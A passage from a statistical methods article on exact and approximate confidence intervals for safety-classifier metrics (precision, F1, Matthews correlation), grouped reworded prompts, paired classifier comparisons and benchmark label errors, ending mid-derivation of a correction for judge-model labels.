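F1 works the same way. In a mixed sample, let $p_{TP}$, $p_{FP}$ and $p_{FN}$ be the cell probabilities for true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 equals $c$ when

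$$2(1-c)\,p_{TP} - c\,p_{FP} - c\,p_{FN} = 0.$$

A program tries one value of $c$ after another. For each value, it computes the weighted sum from the observed table and the same two worst-case tail probabilities as the 2021 method, with zero as the candidate value of the sum. If either probability is below 2.5%, the program drops $c$. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value that remains. Its coverage is at least 95%, because the program drops the true value in at most 5% of tests. (The weights change with $c$, and so does the ranking of the tables, which can leave gaps among the remaining values. An interval from the lowest to the highest covers the gaps.)

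### Precision in real traffic

Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 20 harmful prompts and 0 of 50 harmless ones, and 1% of real traffic is harmful. No other table gives a higher $W_c$, so the upper tail contains only this one, with probability $d^{20}(1-f)^{50}$. If the precision is $c$, then $f = rd$, where $r = \pi(1-c)/[c(1-\pi)]$. Near the limit, this probability is largest at $d = 1$, and the calculation reduces to

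$$(1-r)^{50} = 0.025, \qquad r = 0.0711, \qquad c = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0711} = 0.124.$$

After a test with no errors, the exact lower bound on precision is 12.4%, so about seven in eight flagged prompts could still be harmless.

The value 0.0711 is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the false-positive rate after 0 false alarms in 50. The harmful prompts have almost no effect on the bound, which would be the same if the test had contained only four of them, all detected. Separate Bonferroni limits for the two rates would give a lower bound of 8.8%.

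The harmful share of prompts, $\pi$, affects the bound much more. With the same test results, the bound is 1.4% if one prompt in a thousand is harmful and 61% if one in ten is. Precision rises with $\pi$, so a tester who is unsure of $\pi$ should use its lowest plausible value.

When the classifier detects 18 of 20 harmful prompts and raises a false alarm on 1 of 50 harmless ones, its estimated precision is 31% if 1% of traffic is harmful, as before. Listing the tables for each $c$ gives an exact interval from 8% to 94%, so the tester learns almost nothing about precision in real traffic from these 70 prompts.

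Precision is much easier to handle with a mixed sample. Given the number of flagged items, the number of harmful ones among them is binomial with success probability equal to the precision, so Clopper–Pearson applies directly. The proof is the same as for the detection rate, with the flagged column in place of the harmful row. The lower limit is 83.2% when all 20 flagged items are harmful, and the interval is 74.0% to 99.9% when 18 of 19 are.

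These limits are far above 12.4% because they apply to a different population, the source of the sample, where about two in seven prompts were harmful. A tester would need about 2,000 items to collect 20 harmful prompts from traffic that is 1% harmful. The shortcut also fails for a fixed-count benchmark, where the number of harmful items among those flagged is not binomial.

### An exact interval for F1

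In a mixed sample, F1 has a simple exact interval that needs no search. F1 ignores the true negatives, so only the other three cells matter. Let $S$ be the number of items in them. In the running example, with 18 true positives, 1 false positive and 2 false negatives, $S$ is 21. Given $S$, the number of true positives is binomial with probability

$$q = \frac{p_{TP}}{p_{TP}+p_{FP}+p_{FN}}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_1 = \frac{2p_{TP}}{2p_{TP}+p_{FP}+p_{FN}} = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

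F1 rises with $q$, so the tester can calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for $q$ and convert its limits to F1. For 18 out of 21, the estimate of F1 is 0.923. The interval for $q$ is 0.637 to 0.970, which converts to 0.778 to 0.985 for F1.

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, describe this procedure and a Wald interval as existing methods. They propose two more methods based on the Wilson interval, and prove that these intervals never extend beyond the possible range or shrink to a point. F1 itself is not a binomial proportion, and Anglin concludes from this that Clopper–Pearson and similar intervals do not apply to it, but $q$ is a binomial proportion once $S$ is given, so the exact interval is still available.

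The shortcut requires a mixed sample. In a fixed-count test with 20 harmful prompts, the true positives and false negatives always add up to 20, so $S$ is 20 plus the number of false alarms and does not depend on how many harmful prompts the classifier detected. The tester has to go through the values of $c$ instead.

For a test without errors, both designs give the same lower limit for F1 at the test's own mix of prompts. With 20 harmful prompts, that limit is 0.908. If LR-Guard's score of 100.00 for disinformation is an F1 score based on 44 harmful prompts, its lower limit is 95.8.

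Like precision, F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. When that share drops to 1%, the lower limit on F1 for the perfect test of 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts falls from 0.908 to 0.22, and the estimate in the running example falls from 0.923 to 0.46. An F1 score from a curated benchmark therefore applies only to that benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless prompts, even with an exact interval.

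### The delta method and the bootstrap

Most published intervals for F1 are approximate. The delta method replaces the metric with a straight-line approximation near the estimate and then uses the normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues derive the standard error this way:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat F_1) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat F_1(1-\hat F_1)(2-\hat F_1)}{2\,TP+FP+FN}}.$$

In the running example, the interval is 0.836 to 1.010. The standard error is zero after a perfect test, a defect the Wald interval shares. The approximation is more reasonable for larger samples. *Statistical Formulas for F Measures* (2020) gives similar formulas for the family of F measures, which differ in how they weight precision and the detection rate. In an example with 535 items, one of these measures is 0.861 ± 0.032.

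Urlus, Baak and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve*, tested a normal approximation for precision and the detection rate together. They simulated 5,000 classifiers at each sample size, with 10,000 tests per classifier. Average coverage began to fall short when samples had fewer than about 10,000 items, and the confidence region vanished when the observed precision was 1.

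A likelihood-ratio method did much better. It keeps each pair of values unless the observed table is much less probable under that pair than under the best-fitting pair. Averaged over many simulated classifiers, its coverage was close to the stated level even with 10 items, though coverage for an individual classifier may be lower.

The bootstrap resamples the observed table. Anglin simulated tests with 30 to 500 items, 10% of them in the class of interest, and true values of precision and recall from 0.5 to 0.95. The coverage of the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 items, and was still often below 95% with 100 to 300.

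Anglin's remedy is to add one count to each of the four cells before resampling. With this change, coverage was almost always at the desired level. The reported figures are averages over ranges of sample sizes, so coverage could still be poor at a particular size. The improvement is large, and the method takes only one extra line of code.

The direction of the errors also matters for a safety test, and Anglin examined it for single proportions. When the ordinary bootstrap interval missed the true rate, its lower limit was usually too high, which made the classifier look better than it was. Adding one success and one failure to the data roughly balanced errors in the two directions. Adding two of each overcorrected, so the upper limit was often too low.

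### Credible intervals and their priors

*A Bayesian interpretation of the confusion matrix* (Caelen, 2017) gives the four unknown cell probabilities a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several probabilities that add up to 1. To update it, the tester adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters. With the uniform prior, whose four parameters are all 1, the running example gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 19, 2, 3 and 50. The tester draws a few thousand sets of cell probabilities from it and can use the same draws for any metric, by computing the metric for each set and taking the middle 95% of the values.

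Bowyer and colleagues recommend this credible interval for F1. They compared several intervals on simulated tests with 3 to 100 items. The credible interval's coverage stayed close to the stated level, while the bootstrap's was consistently too low. However, as in their experiment with accuracies, they drew the true values from the same prior used to compute the interval, here a uniform prior on the cell probabilities. They tried mismatched priors for accuracies and for comparisons between models, but not for F1.

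A uniform prior over the four cells is far from uniform over F1. It gives $q$ a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2, so the prior probability of an F1 above 0.9 is only 3.3%. This prior pulls the interval down because it gives good safety classifiers such a low probability. The table shows the effect for two mixed samples. The last column gives each method's coverage when the true F1 is 0.974 ($q = 0.95$) and exactly 20 items fall into the three relevant cells.

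| 95% interval for F1 | 18 true positives, 1 false positive, 2 false negatives | 20 true positives, no errors | Coverage at a true F1 of 0.974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.836 to 1.010 | 1 to 1 | 64% |
| Dirichlet credible interval, uniform prior | 0.759 to 0.961 | 0.871 to 0.994 | 74% |
| Wilson interval for $q$, converted | 0.791 to 0.974 | 0.912 to 1 | 92% |
| Exact | 0.778 to 0.985 | 0.908 to 1 | 98% |

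The two worst methods fail in opposite directions. The delta method fails mainly after a perfect test, when it gives an F1 of exactly 1. The credible interval fails by lying entirely below the true value. With 20 items in the relevant cells, its upper limit never exceeds 0.994, so it can't contain a true F1 of 0.995. Underestimating F1 is the safer mistake, but the interval still doesn't provide 95% coverage for a good classifier.

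Anglin's bootstrap adds the same four counts as the uniform prior but is less affected by this problem. After a perfect test on 70 items, about 13% of resamples contain neither of the two added errors, so the upper limit is still 1.

In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021) replace the single Dirichlet distribution with separate beta distributions for the harmful share, the detection rate and the rate of correct labels on harmless items. This suits safety tests better, because the tester can fix the harmful share or replace it with the share in real traffic. With uniform priors on the two rates and a harmful share of 1%, the error-free test of 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts gives a credible interval for precision of 12% to 95%. The lower limit is almost the same as the exact one. Tötsch and Hoffmann also warn that uniform priors on these rates imply non-uniform priors on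 other metrics.

Bowyer and colleagues also find a mistake in Caelen's original procedure. Caelen simulates new confusion matrices from the drawn probabilities and computes the metric from them, which adds the random variation of a second test. In their example, a classifier labels one item and gets it right. Caelen's procedure then allows only two values for the accuracy, 0 and 1, although an accuracy of 0 is impossible after a correct answer. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by computing F1 directly from the drawn probabilities.

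The choice of prior matters most when a cell has few counts. Urlus and colleagues compared three standard priors on a table with a single false positive and got clearly different regions for precision and the detection rate. Anyone who reports a credible interval for a nearly perfect classifier should state the prior and show the result under at least one other.

### Any function of the cells

Some metrics have no shortcut of this kind. One example is the highest miss rate among several harm categories, which a safety team might care about more than the average. Sachs and colleagues extend the exact method to any continuous function $\tau$ of the cell probabilities. To test whether the metric is at most $\psi_0$ after observing the table $t$, they define the p-value

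$$p(t,\psi_0) = \sup_{\theta:\ \tau(\theta)\,\le\,\psi_0}\ \sum_{t^*:\ G(t^*)\,\ge\,G(t)} P(t^* \mid \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is a full set of cell probabilities and $G$ is a statistic that ranks the possible tables, usually the metric computed from the observed proportions. The lower confidence limit is the smallest $\psi_0$ with a p-value above 2.5%, and the same test in the opposite direction gives the upper limit. For a weighted sum, these bounds are the same as before.

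Sachs and colleagues' R package, xactonomial, estimates the supremum by Monte Carlo search. It draws random sets of cell probabilities, discards those that violate the hypothesis, calculates the tail probability for the rest and keeps the largest. Sachs and colleagues prove that the result converges to the exact p-value as the number of draws grows. With a finite number of draws, any error makes the p-value too small, as in the 2021 search.

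The search is harder for good classifiers, because few random draws satisfy the hypotheses that determine the upper limit. Only about one uniform draw in 2,550 has an F1 above 0.99. The package can also draw near the observed proportions, which reduces the problem.

Sachs and colleagues compared their intervals with bootstrap intervals in simulations of two metrics. The first was the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how similar two or more distributions are. With 5 to 20 observations per sample, their interval's coverage was between 94.8% and 99.2%, while the bootstrap's was between 0.1% and 83.8%.

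The second metric was the largest of several cell probabilities. The exact interval's coverage was between 95.4% and 99.0%. When three cells had equal probabilities, the bootstrap interval's coverage was at most 8.2%, even with 40 observations. The largest observed proportion is then nearly always above the true value of one third, and resampling raises it further. A bootstrap interval for the worst harm category would have the same problem if several categories were about equally bad.

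These simulations took about 7,200 hours of processor time. A single interval takes much less time to compute, and the sample-size limits given earlier are less severe for one confusion matrix. A mixed sample of 70 items has 62,196 possible two-by-two tables, which a computer can list easily.

The choice of ranking statistic matters when the metric is a ratio. In the perfect test of 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, the estimated precision is 100%. It would also be 100% if the classifier had detected fewer harmful prompts, even just one, and raised no false alarms. Ranking the tables by estimated precision puts all of these results in the same tail. At a harmful share of 1%, this lowers the exact lower limit from 12.4% to 0.18%, which is below the precision of flagging prompts at random.

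The guarantee holds for any ranking, so both limits are valid. But the second is useless because it does not rule out a classifier that detects 0.35% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones. For precision, the tester should therefore rank the tables by $W_c$.

### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true labels and the classifier's labels, with each label coded as 0 or 1:

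$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labels. Its advocates prefer it to F1 because it uses all four cells. It is 0.894 in the running example, but it also depends on the harmful share. If that share were 1% and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, the coefficient would be 0.52.

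Setting this formula equal to $c$ gives a nonlinear equation, so the tester needs the general method. For the perfect test of 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, the tail contains only one table. A search over the two rates gives an exact lower limit of 0.875 at the test's own mix and 0.34 at a harmful share of 1%.

Large-sample intervals for the Matthews correlation use the delta method, often with Fisher's z transformation. The transformation stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so the limits stay within that range when converted back. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, simulated 100,000 tests for each of several three-class settings. With 50 items and very unequal classes, the interval for the average of the three class-by-class correlations had 83% coverage without the transformation and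 85% with it. The interval for a single correlation across all three classes did better, with coverage between 93% and 96% after the transformation.

With 400 items, coverage was at least 93.9% in every setting, but none of these settings had a nearly perfect classifier. Neither version is usable after a perfect score, because the delta method gives an interval of zero width and the transformed estimate is infinite.

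## Groups of related prompts and two classifiers tested on the same prompts

The intervals so far assume that test items with the same true label are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption by including several wordings of the same harmful request. A classifier that catches one wording will often catch the others, so five wordings of one request give less information than five unrelated requests.

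But a classifier can label rewordings of the same text differently. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot responses and gave them to six safety classifiers. When a classifier labeled the original unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase got the opposite label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the classifier. When it labeled the original safe with high confidence, this happened in less than 1% of cases. Some of the figures for unsafe responses match fractions with small denominators (35.71% is 5/14, for example), so they probably come from few responses. A tester therefore can't assume that wordings are independent or that they all give the same result.

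Suppose a test has 20 harmful requests with five wordings each, and the classifier catches either all five wordings of a request or none. Its true detection rate is 90%. If a tester treats the 100 prompts as independent and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula, the 95% interval contains the true rate only when the classifier catches 17, 18 or 19 requests, so the coverage is 74.5% instead of at least 95%. The classifier catches all 20 requests in 12% of such tests, and the lower limit is then 96.4%.

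### Counting wordings caught per request

The multinomial method can handle this dependence if the tester counts requests instead of items. Suppose each request has $m$ wordings, and let $q_j$ be the probability that the classifier catches exactly $j$ of them. Every request then falls into one of $m+1$ cells, from 0 caught to $m$ caught. If the requests are independent of each other, the counts in these cells are multinomial, whatever the dependence within a request. The detection rate is a weighted sum of the cells:

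$$D = \sum_{j=0}^{m} \frac{j}{m}\, q_j.$$

After a perfect test with 20 requests, the upper tail contains only the observed result, which has probability $q_m^{20}$. For the lower limit, the tester needs the largest value of this probability when $D = L$. Every term in the sum is at least zero and the last one is $q_m$, so $q_m$ can't be larger than $L$. It equals $L$ when the classifier catches either every wording of a request or none. The limit therefore solves

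$$L^{20} = 0.025, \qquad L_L = 0.025^{1/20} = 0.832.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson limit for 20 independent items. Treating all 100 wordings as independent would have given $0.025^{1/100} = 0.964$.

The number of wordings doesn't appear in the equation, so after a perfect test, ten wordings per request would give the same guaranteed limit as five. More wordings can still reveal weaknesses. Doubling the number of requests to 40 would raise the limit to 0.912.

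If the classifier catches 95 of the 100 wordings, the exact interval is 0.751 to 0.999, the same as Clopper–Pearson for 19 of 20. The interval is the same whether the five misses belong to one request or to five different ones. Five misses in five different requests are clear evidence that the classifier's result depends on how a request is worded, but the interval of Batterton and colleagues does not use this evidence because it ranks results only by the estimated rate.

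### The interval of Michael, Chen and Tian

Michael and colleagues designed their exact interval for repeated yes-or-no measurements on the same people, such as attendance records that an employer uses to estimate the share of working time lost to illness. Their method uses the same cells and weights as above but ranks results differently.

For each candidate rate, the program draws many sets of cell probabilities that give this rate. For each set, it simulates new samples and calculates the proportion that lie at least as far from the candidate rate as the observed sample does. It keeps the candidate if the largest of these proportions is above 5%.

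The program can measure distance in estimated standard errors, so the variation between requests affects the result. The estimated standard error would be zero after a perfect test, so one version first adds a single observation, divided equally among the cells. As with the Blaker interval, the lower limit is not necessarily a 97.5% bound on its own, because the distance combines deviations in both directions.

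The simulations used four cells and, for each setting, 1,000 samples of 10, 30 and 50 subjects. In one series, almost all subjects fell into a single cell at one end of the range, as they would for a nearly perfect classifier. The exact interval's coverage was consistently one to two percentage points above the stated level. The large-sample interval's coverage was below the stated level, and furthest below it when there were few subjects or some cell probabilities were near zero.

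Their real data come from 537 children checked for wheezing once a year from age 7 to 10. The children were wheezing at 15.2% of the checks. The exact interval is 0.130 to 0.181, and the large-sample interval is 0.130 to 0.174. (They give the length of the exact interval as 0.055, but its endpoints are 0.051 apart.) With so many children, the exact method changes only the upper limit. Ignoring the repeated measurements would have been a larger mistake than using the large-sample interval. A Wald interval that treats all 2,148 checks as independent runs from 0.137 to 0.167, which is about a third shorter than the large-sample interval that accounts for the grouping.

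### Design effect and effective sample size

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, the variance of an estimate from grouped data divided by its variance with the same number of independent items. For groups of $m$ items it is approximately

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m-1), \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. For the wheezing data, the two large-sample intervals imply a design effect of about 2, so the 2,148 checks gave as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. For 20 requests with five wordings each, a $\rho$ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 71. If $\rho$ is 1, it is 20, the sample size used to calculate the exact limit of 0.832.

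Anglin puts the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula in place of $n$. Since $\rho$ is itself an estimate from a limited number of groups, there is a further adjustment for degrees of freedom. With $G$ groups,

$$n^*_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{eff}} \times \left(\frac{z}{t_{G-1}}\right)^2,$$

where $t_{G-1}$ is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution. With 20 groups, $t$ is 2.09 instead of 1.96, and the effective sample size drops from 71 to 63.

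Clustered standard errors are a more common remedy. Bowyer and colleagues give the formula

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clust}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{i,t}-\bar y)(y_{j,t}-\bar y),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if the classifier catches wording $i$ of request $t$ and 0 otherwise, and SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term is positive when wordings of the same request tend to give the same result.

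The table compares these methods for 20 requests with five wordings each. The adjusted Wilson row assumes that $\rho$ is 0.1.

| 95% interval | 100 of 100 caught | 95 caught, all misses in one request | 95 caught, misses in five requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson on 100 items | 0.964 to 1 | 0.887 to 0.984 | 0.887 to 0.984 |
| Clustered standard error | 1 to 1 | 0.854 to 1.046 | 0.912 to 0.988 |
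| Adjusted Wilson | 0.942 to 1 | 0.866 to 0.982 | 0.866 to 0.982 |
| Exact, any dependence | 0.832 to 1 | 0.751 to 0.999 | 0.751 to 0.999 |

The clustered standard error depends on the pattern of misses, but after a perfect test it is zero, like the ordinary standard error. For the adjusted Wilson interval, the tester must estimate $\rho$ by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. Both are zero after a perfect test, so the lower limit of 0.942 depends entirely on an assumed value of $\rho$. The exact interval can be computed without a value of $\rho$, but it is very wide if the true dependence is weak.

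### How well the adjustments work

Anglin simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The chance of a correct label had a mean of 90% across people and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which makes $\rho$ about 0.11. Each sample had 5 to 50 people, with about 3 or about 30 texts per person.

With 30 texts per person, the unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval had a coverage of only about 65%. The design effect was $1 + 0.11 \times 29$, or about 4.2, so the interval should have been about twice as long. It therefore extended about 1 standard error on each side instead of 2, which gives a coverage of roughly two thirds.

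| 20 people, about 30 texts each | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Bootstrap that resamples people | 91.7% |
| Bootstrap that resamples people, then their texts | 94.7% |

Both bootstraps in the table include an invented person with one success and one failure. With about three texts per person, the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals with both adjustments also had coverage of around 95%, while the Wald interval fell short even after adjustment. Anglin notes that these results come from one level of performance and one correlation structure. They don't show how the adjustments behave for a classifier that catches 99% of harmful prompts.

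A tester who draws every item separately at random from the population of interest doesn't need to adjust for grouping. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts this way, about 2.6 per person, the ordinary intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time. A tester who samples individual prompts from a traffic log can therefore use the ordinary intervals for the detection rate in that log, even if some prompts come from the same user. The ordinary intervals aren't suitable if the tester writes 20 requests and rewords each one, because those prompts aren't drawn separately.

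Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$. The overall rate $\theta$ has a uniform prior, and $d$, which determines how similar the groups are, has an exponential prior with mean 1. The number of successes in a group then has a beta-binomial distribution. A program draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior, weights each pair by the likelihood of the data, and takes percentiles of $\theta$.

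They simulated data from the same model and compared the Bayesian interval for grouped data with Wald, clustered, bootstrap, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. Only the Bayesian interval for grouped data had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Its coverage stayed close to the stated level when they drew $\theta$ from other distributions or fixed it at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The intervals that assume independent items did so badly partly because the simulated dependence was strong. In this model $\rho$ equals $1/(1+d)$, which is 0.5 when $d$ is 1.

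For the perfect test of 20 requests with five wordings each, the lower limit of the Bayesian interval is about 0.89. This is much more useful than 0.832 if the model is right, but it isn't guaranteed. If the classifier catches either all or none of each request's wordings and its true detection rate is 88%, the limit will be too high in 7.8% of tests. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for grouped data. The exact interval is one, and it is the right choice if a decision depends on the lower limit and nobody knows how strong the dependence between wordings is.

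### Groups of different sizes

If requests have different numbers of wordings, the tester has to decide how to define the detection rate. It can be an average over requests, where each request counts equally, or an average over items, where a request with eight wordings counts four times as much as one with two.

When the tester has fixed the number of wordings in advance, requests with the same number of wordings can form one row, and the method of Batterton and colleagues combines the rows. Suppose ten requests have two wordings each, ten have eight each, and the classifier catches all 100 items. If each request counts equally, the lower limit is still 0.832. If each item counts equally, the requests with eight wordings make up 80% of the total, and in the least favourable case all the misses are among them. The detection rate for those ten requests can be as low as $0.025^{1/10} = 0.692$,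 so the limit is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.692 = 0.753$.

It is usually better to weight requests equally, because the number of wordings of each request often depends on how easily the test's author could think of more. Michael and colleagues leave to future work the case where the number of observations per person is random.

The approximate methods adapt more easily to groups of unequal size. The beta-binomial model accepts groups of any size, and Anglin's formula uses the average size and was tested in simulations where group sizes varied. Clustered standard errors also allow unequal sizes but are unreliable when there are few groups. The review *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* cites simulations that favour corrected standard errors when there are fewer than 50 groups, and most single harm categories have fewer than 50 distinct requests. *Can the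 buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* describes a simple correction that multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and uses the t distribution. Even with this correction, coverage was unsatisfactory in some settings with few groups and strong correlations.

### Two classifiers on the same prompts

When a tester runs two classifiers, A and B, on the same prompts, their detection rates are also dependent because some prompts are hard for both. The interval for two separate rows therefore doesn't apply, and the tester should again count each prompt once. Each harmful prompt falls into one of four cells: both classifiers flag it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. A's detection rate minus B's is a weighted sum of the proportions of harmful prompts in these cells, with weights 0, 1, −1 and 0.

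The example below uses counts from a medical study of 21 children in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). We relabel them as results for two classifiers tested on the same 21 harmful prompts.

| | B flags | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 12 | 7 |
| A misses | 1 | 1 |

A catches 19 prompts and B catches 13, so the estimated difference is 6/21, or 0.29. The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the classifiers disagree, as Fay (2020) explains in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*. If the two detection rates are equal, each disagreement is equally likely to favour A or B. The number that favour A, out of $b$ for A and $c$ for B, is then binomial with probability ½. Here $b = 7$ and $c = 1$, so the two-sided p-value is

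$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{8}{0}+\binom{8}{1}}{2^8} = \frac{18}{256} = 0.070.$$

This is equivalent to a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of disagreements that favour A. For 7 of 8, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.997 and contains ½, so the test doesn't reject equality at the 5% level.

This interval can be converted into one for the difference in detection rates by treating the share of disagreements, here 8/21, as known. The result is −0.02 to 0.38, but the upper limit can never exceed 8/21, however large the true difference is. If all the disagreements favour A, the upper limit equals the estimate. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, criticises this "exact" conditional interval for being effectively one-sided in that case and for its poor coverage.

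The interval of Batterton and colleagues has guaranteed coverage, but it runs from about −0.15 to 0.65. It is wide because its lower limit is set by the least favourable cell probabilities, under which the classifiers would disagree on about 95% of prompts, although they actually disagreed on only 8 of the 21. The method ranks tables by $b - c$ alone, so it can't take the number of disagreements into account. A table with 14 disagreements favouring A and 7 favouring B therefore counts as stronger evidence for A than the observed table, because its $b - c$ is 7 and the observed value is 6.

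Dividing by the square root of the number of disagreements fixes the ranking. The statistic

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is 2.12 for the observed table and 1.53 for the table with 14 and 7. Fagerland and colleagues describe an exact test that uses this ranking and takes the worst case over the unknown probability of a disagreement. Its p-value is 0.035, half that of the exact McNemar test. It applies the same principle as the 2021 interval, and only the ranking differs.

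Some exact intervals for paired data improve on the simple ranking. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) applies the h-function method, described earlier for independent rows, to approximate paired intervals. It also mentions the R package ExactCIdiff, which computes an exact interval. For a quick approximate answer, the tester can add one disagreement in each direction and then use the Wald formula for pairs, which gives 0.01 to 0.51 in the example.

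### Which paired test to use

Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each test wrongly rejects equality in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, where the permitted rate is 5%. The exact McNemar test averaged 2.0% overall and only 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs. The exact test based on $z$ averaged 3.7%. A mid-p version of McNemar's test averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any setting, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit. To detect a true difference of 25 percentage points with 80% probability, the exact McNemar test needed an average of 49 pairs, and the other two tests each needed 43.

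They advise against ever using the exact McNemar test. This advice is reasonable when the test based on $z$ is available, since that test also guarantees the error rate. The mid-p version is much easier to calculate, and its p-value in the example is 0.039.

A comparison on the same prompts can contain few disagreements. *Lost in the Request* (2026) studies how the wording of requests affects email agents. In its comparisons on one set of questions about emails, the median number of disagreements was 18, and 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than 10. The study uses the exact McNemar test for these comparisons because a bootstrap over all items treats a handful of results in the same direction as a stable average. Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 5 of 100 prompts and all five disagreements favour A. A bootstrap sample shows no advantage for A only if it contains none of those five prompts,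 which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.012. The exact McNemar p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran a paired experiment. They drew the two models' true success rates independently from a uniform distribution and made the models' results correlated, usually positively. With few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tested had coverage far below the stated level. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation, and consider one that ignores it a reasonable, simpler alternative. When they fixed the true rates, the paired Bayesian and normal-approximation intervals had similar coverage when the rates were equal, but the Bayesian interval did better when they differed. They describe normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals as the competitors, so the experiment is not evidence against exact paired intervals.

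If the test set also contains several wordings of each request, all of these paired tests have the problem from the start of this section, because they treat every wording as a separate trial. For each request, the tester can instead record how many more wordings A caught than B did. With five wordings this number ranges from −5 to 5, which gives 11 cells and again a weighted sum. A simpler option is to record only which classifier caught more wordings of each request and apply the McNemar calculation to those results. This tests whether A is more likely than B to do better on a request, which is not quite the same as testing whether A has a higher detection rate.

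## Errors that a sampling interval does not cover

An exact interval assumes that the labels are right, that the tester fixed the classifier's settings and the metric before seeing the counts, and that the prompts come from the population the claim is about. If one of these assumptions fails, a larger test set only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts labelled harmless, but 2% of them are in fact harmful. The classifier flags 90% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags about 180 of the 200 mislabelled prompts and about 10 of the other 9,800, and the measured false-positive rate is

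$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.019.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval for 190 flags in 10,000 is 1.6% to 2.2%, nowhere near the true rate of 0.1%.

Audits of safety benchmarks suggest that 2% is optimistic. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a common source of safety prompts, and disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had two language models relabel 150 items from six benchmarks under each benchmark's own policy. Their rate of agreement with the original labels implies that they disputed about 6% of the items. Some of these disputed labels are not errors, because people differ on what counts as harmful.

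If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each row is wrong at random, the Youden index shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its true value. With 6% wrong labels, a perfect classifier would score 0.88. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) uses the same factor for a related measure and notes that it holds only for independent, symmetric errors. Real label errors probably cluster among borderline prompts, which are also hard for the classifier.

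Developers often check the labels of the items their classifier got wrong. *GLiGuard* reports that a substantial share of its apparent errors came from doubtful labels, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the same for most of its apparent misses. This check favours the classifier, because it never finds the wrong labels that the classifier agreed with. In the example, a reviewer who checks the 190 flagged prompts will find the 180 harmful ones and get the false-positive rate almost exactly right. But 20 harmful prompts that the classifier missed remain in the harmless row, so if the tester moves only the 180 to the harmful row, the detection rate will be too high. To correct it, the tester also has to check a random sample of the prompts the classifier did not flag.

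### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When there are too many items to check by hand, testers often let a language model act as judge and supply the labels. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful items in a batch and $p^*$ the share that the judge calls harmful. If the judge recognises harmful items with probability $s$ (its sensitivity) and harmless ones with probability $c$ (its specificity), then

$$p^* = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p^* + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

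Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Its denominator is the judge's Youden index. If the batch consists of the prompts a safety classifier flagged, $p$ is the classifier's precision.

The tester has to estimate $s$ and $c$ from a calibration set, which has human labels as well as the judge's. With $n$ items in the batch and $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless items in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

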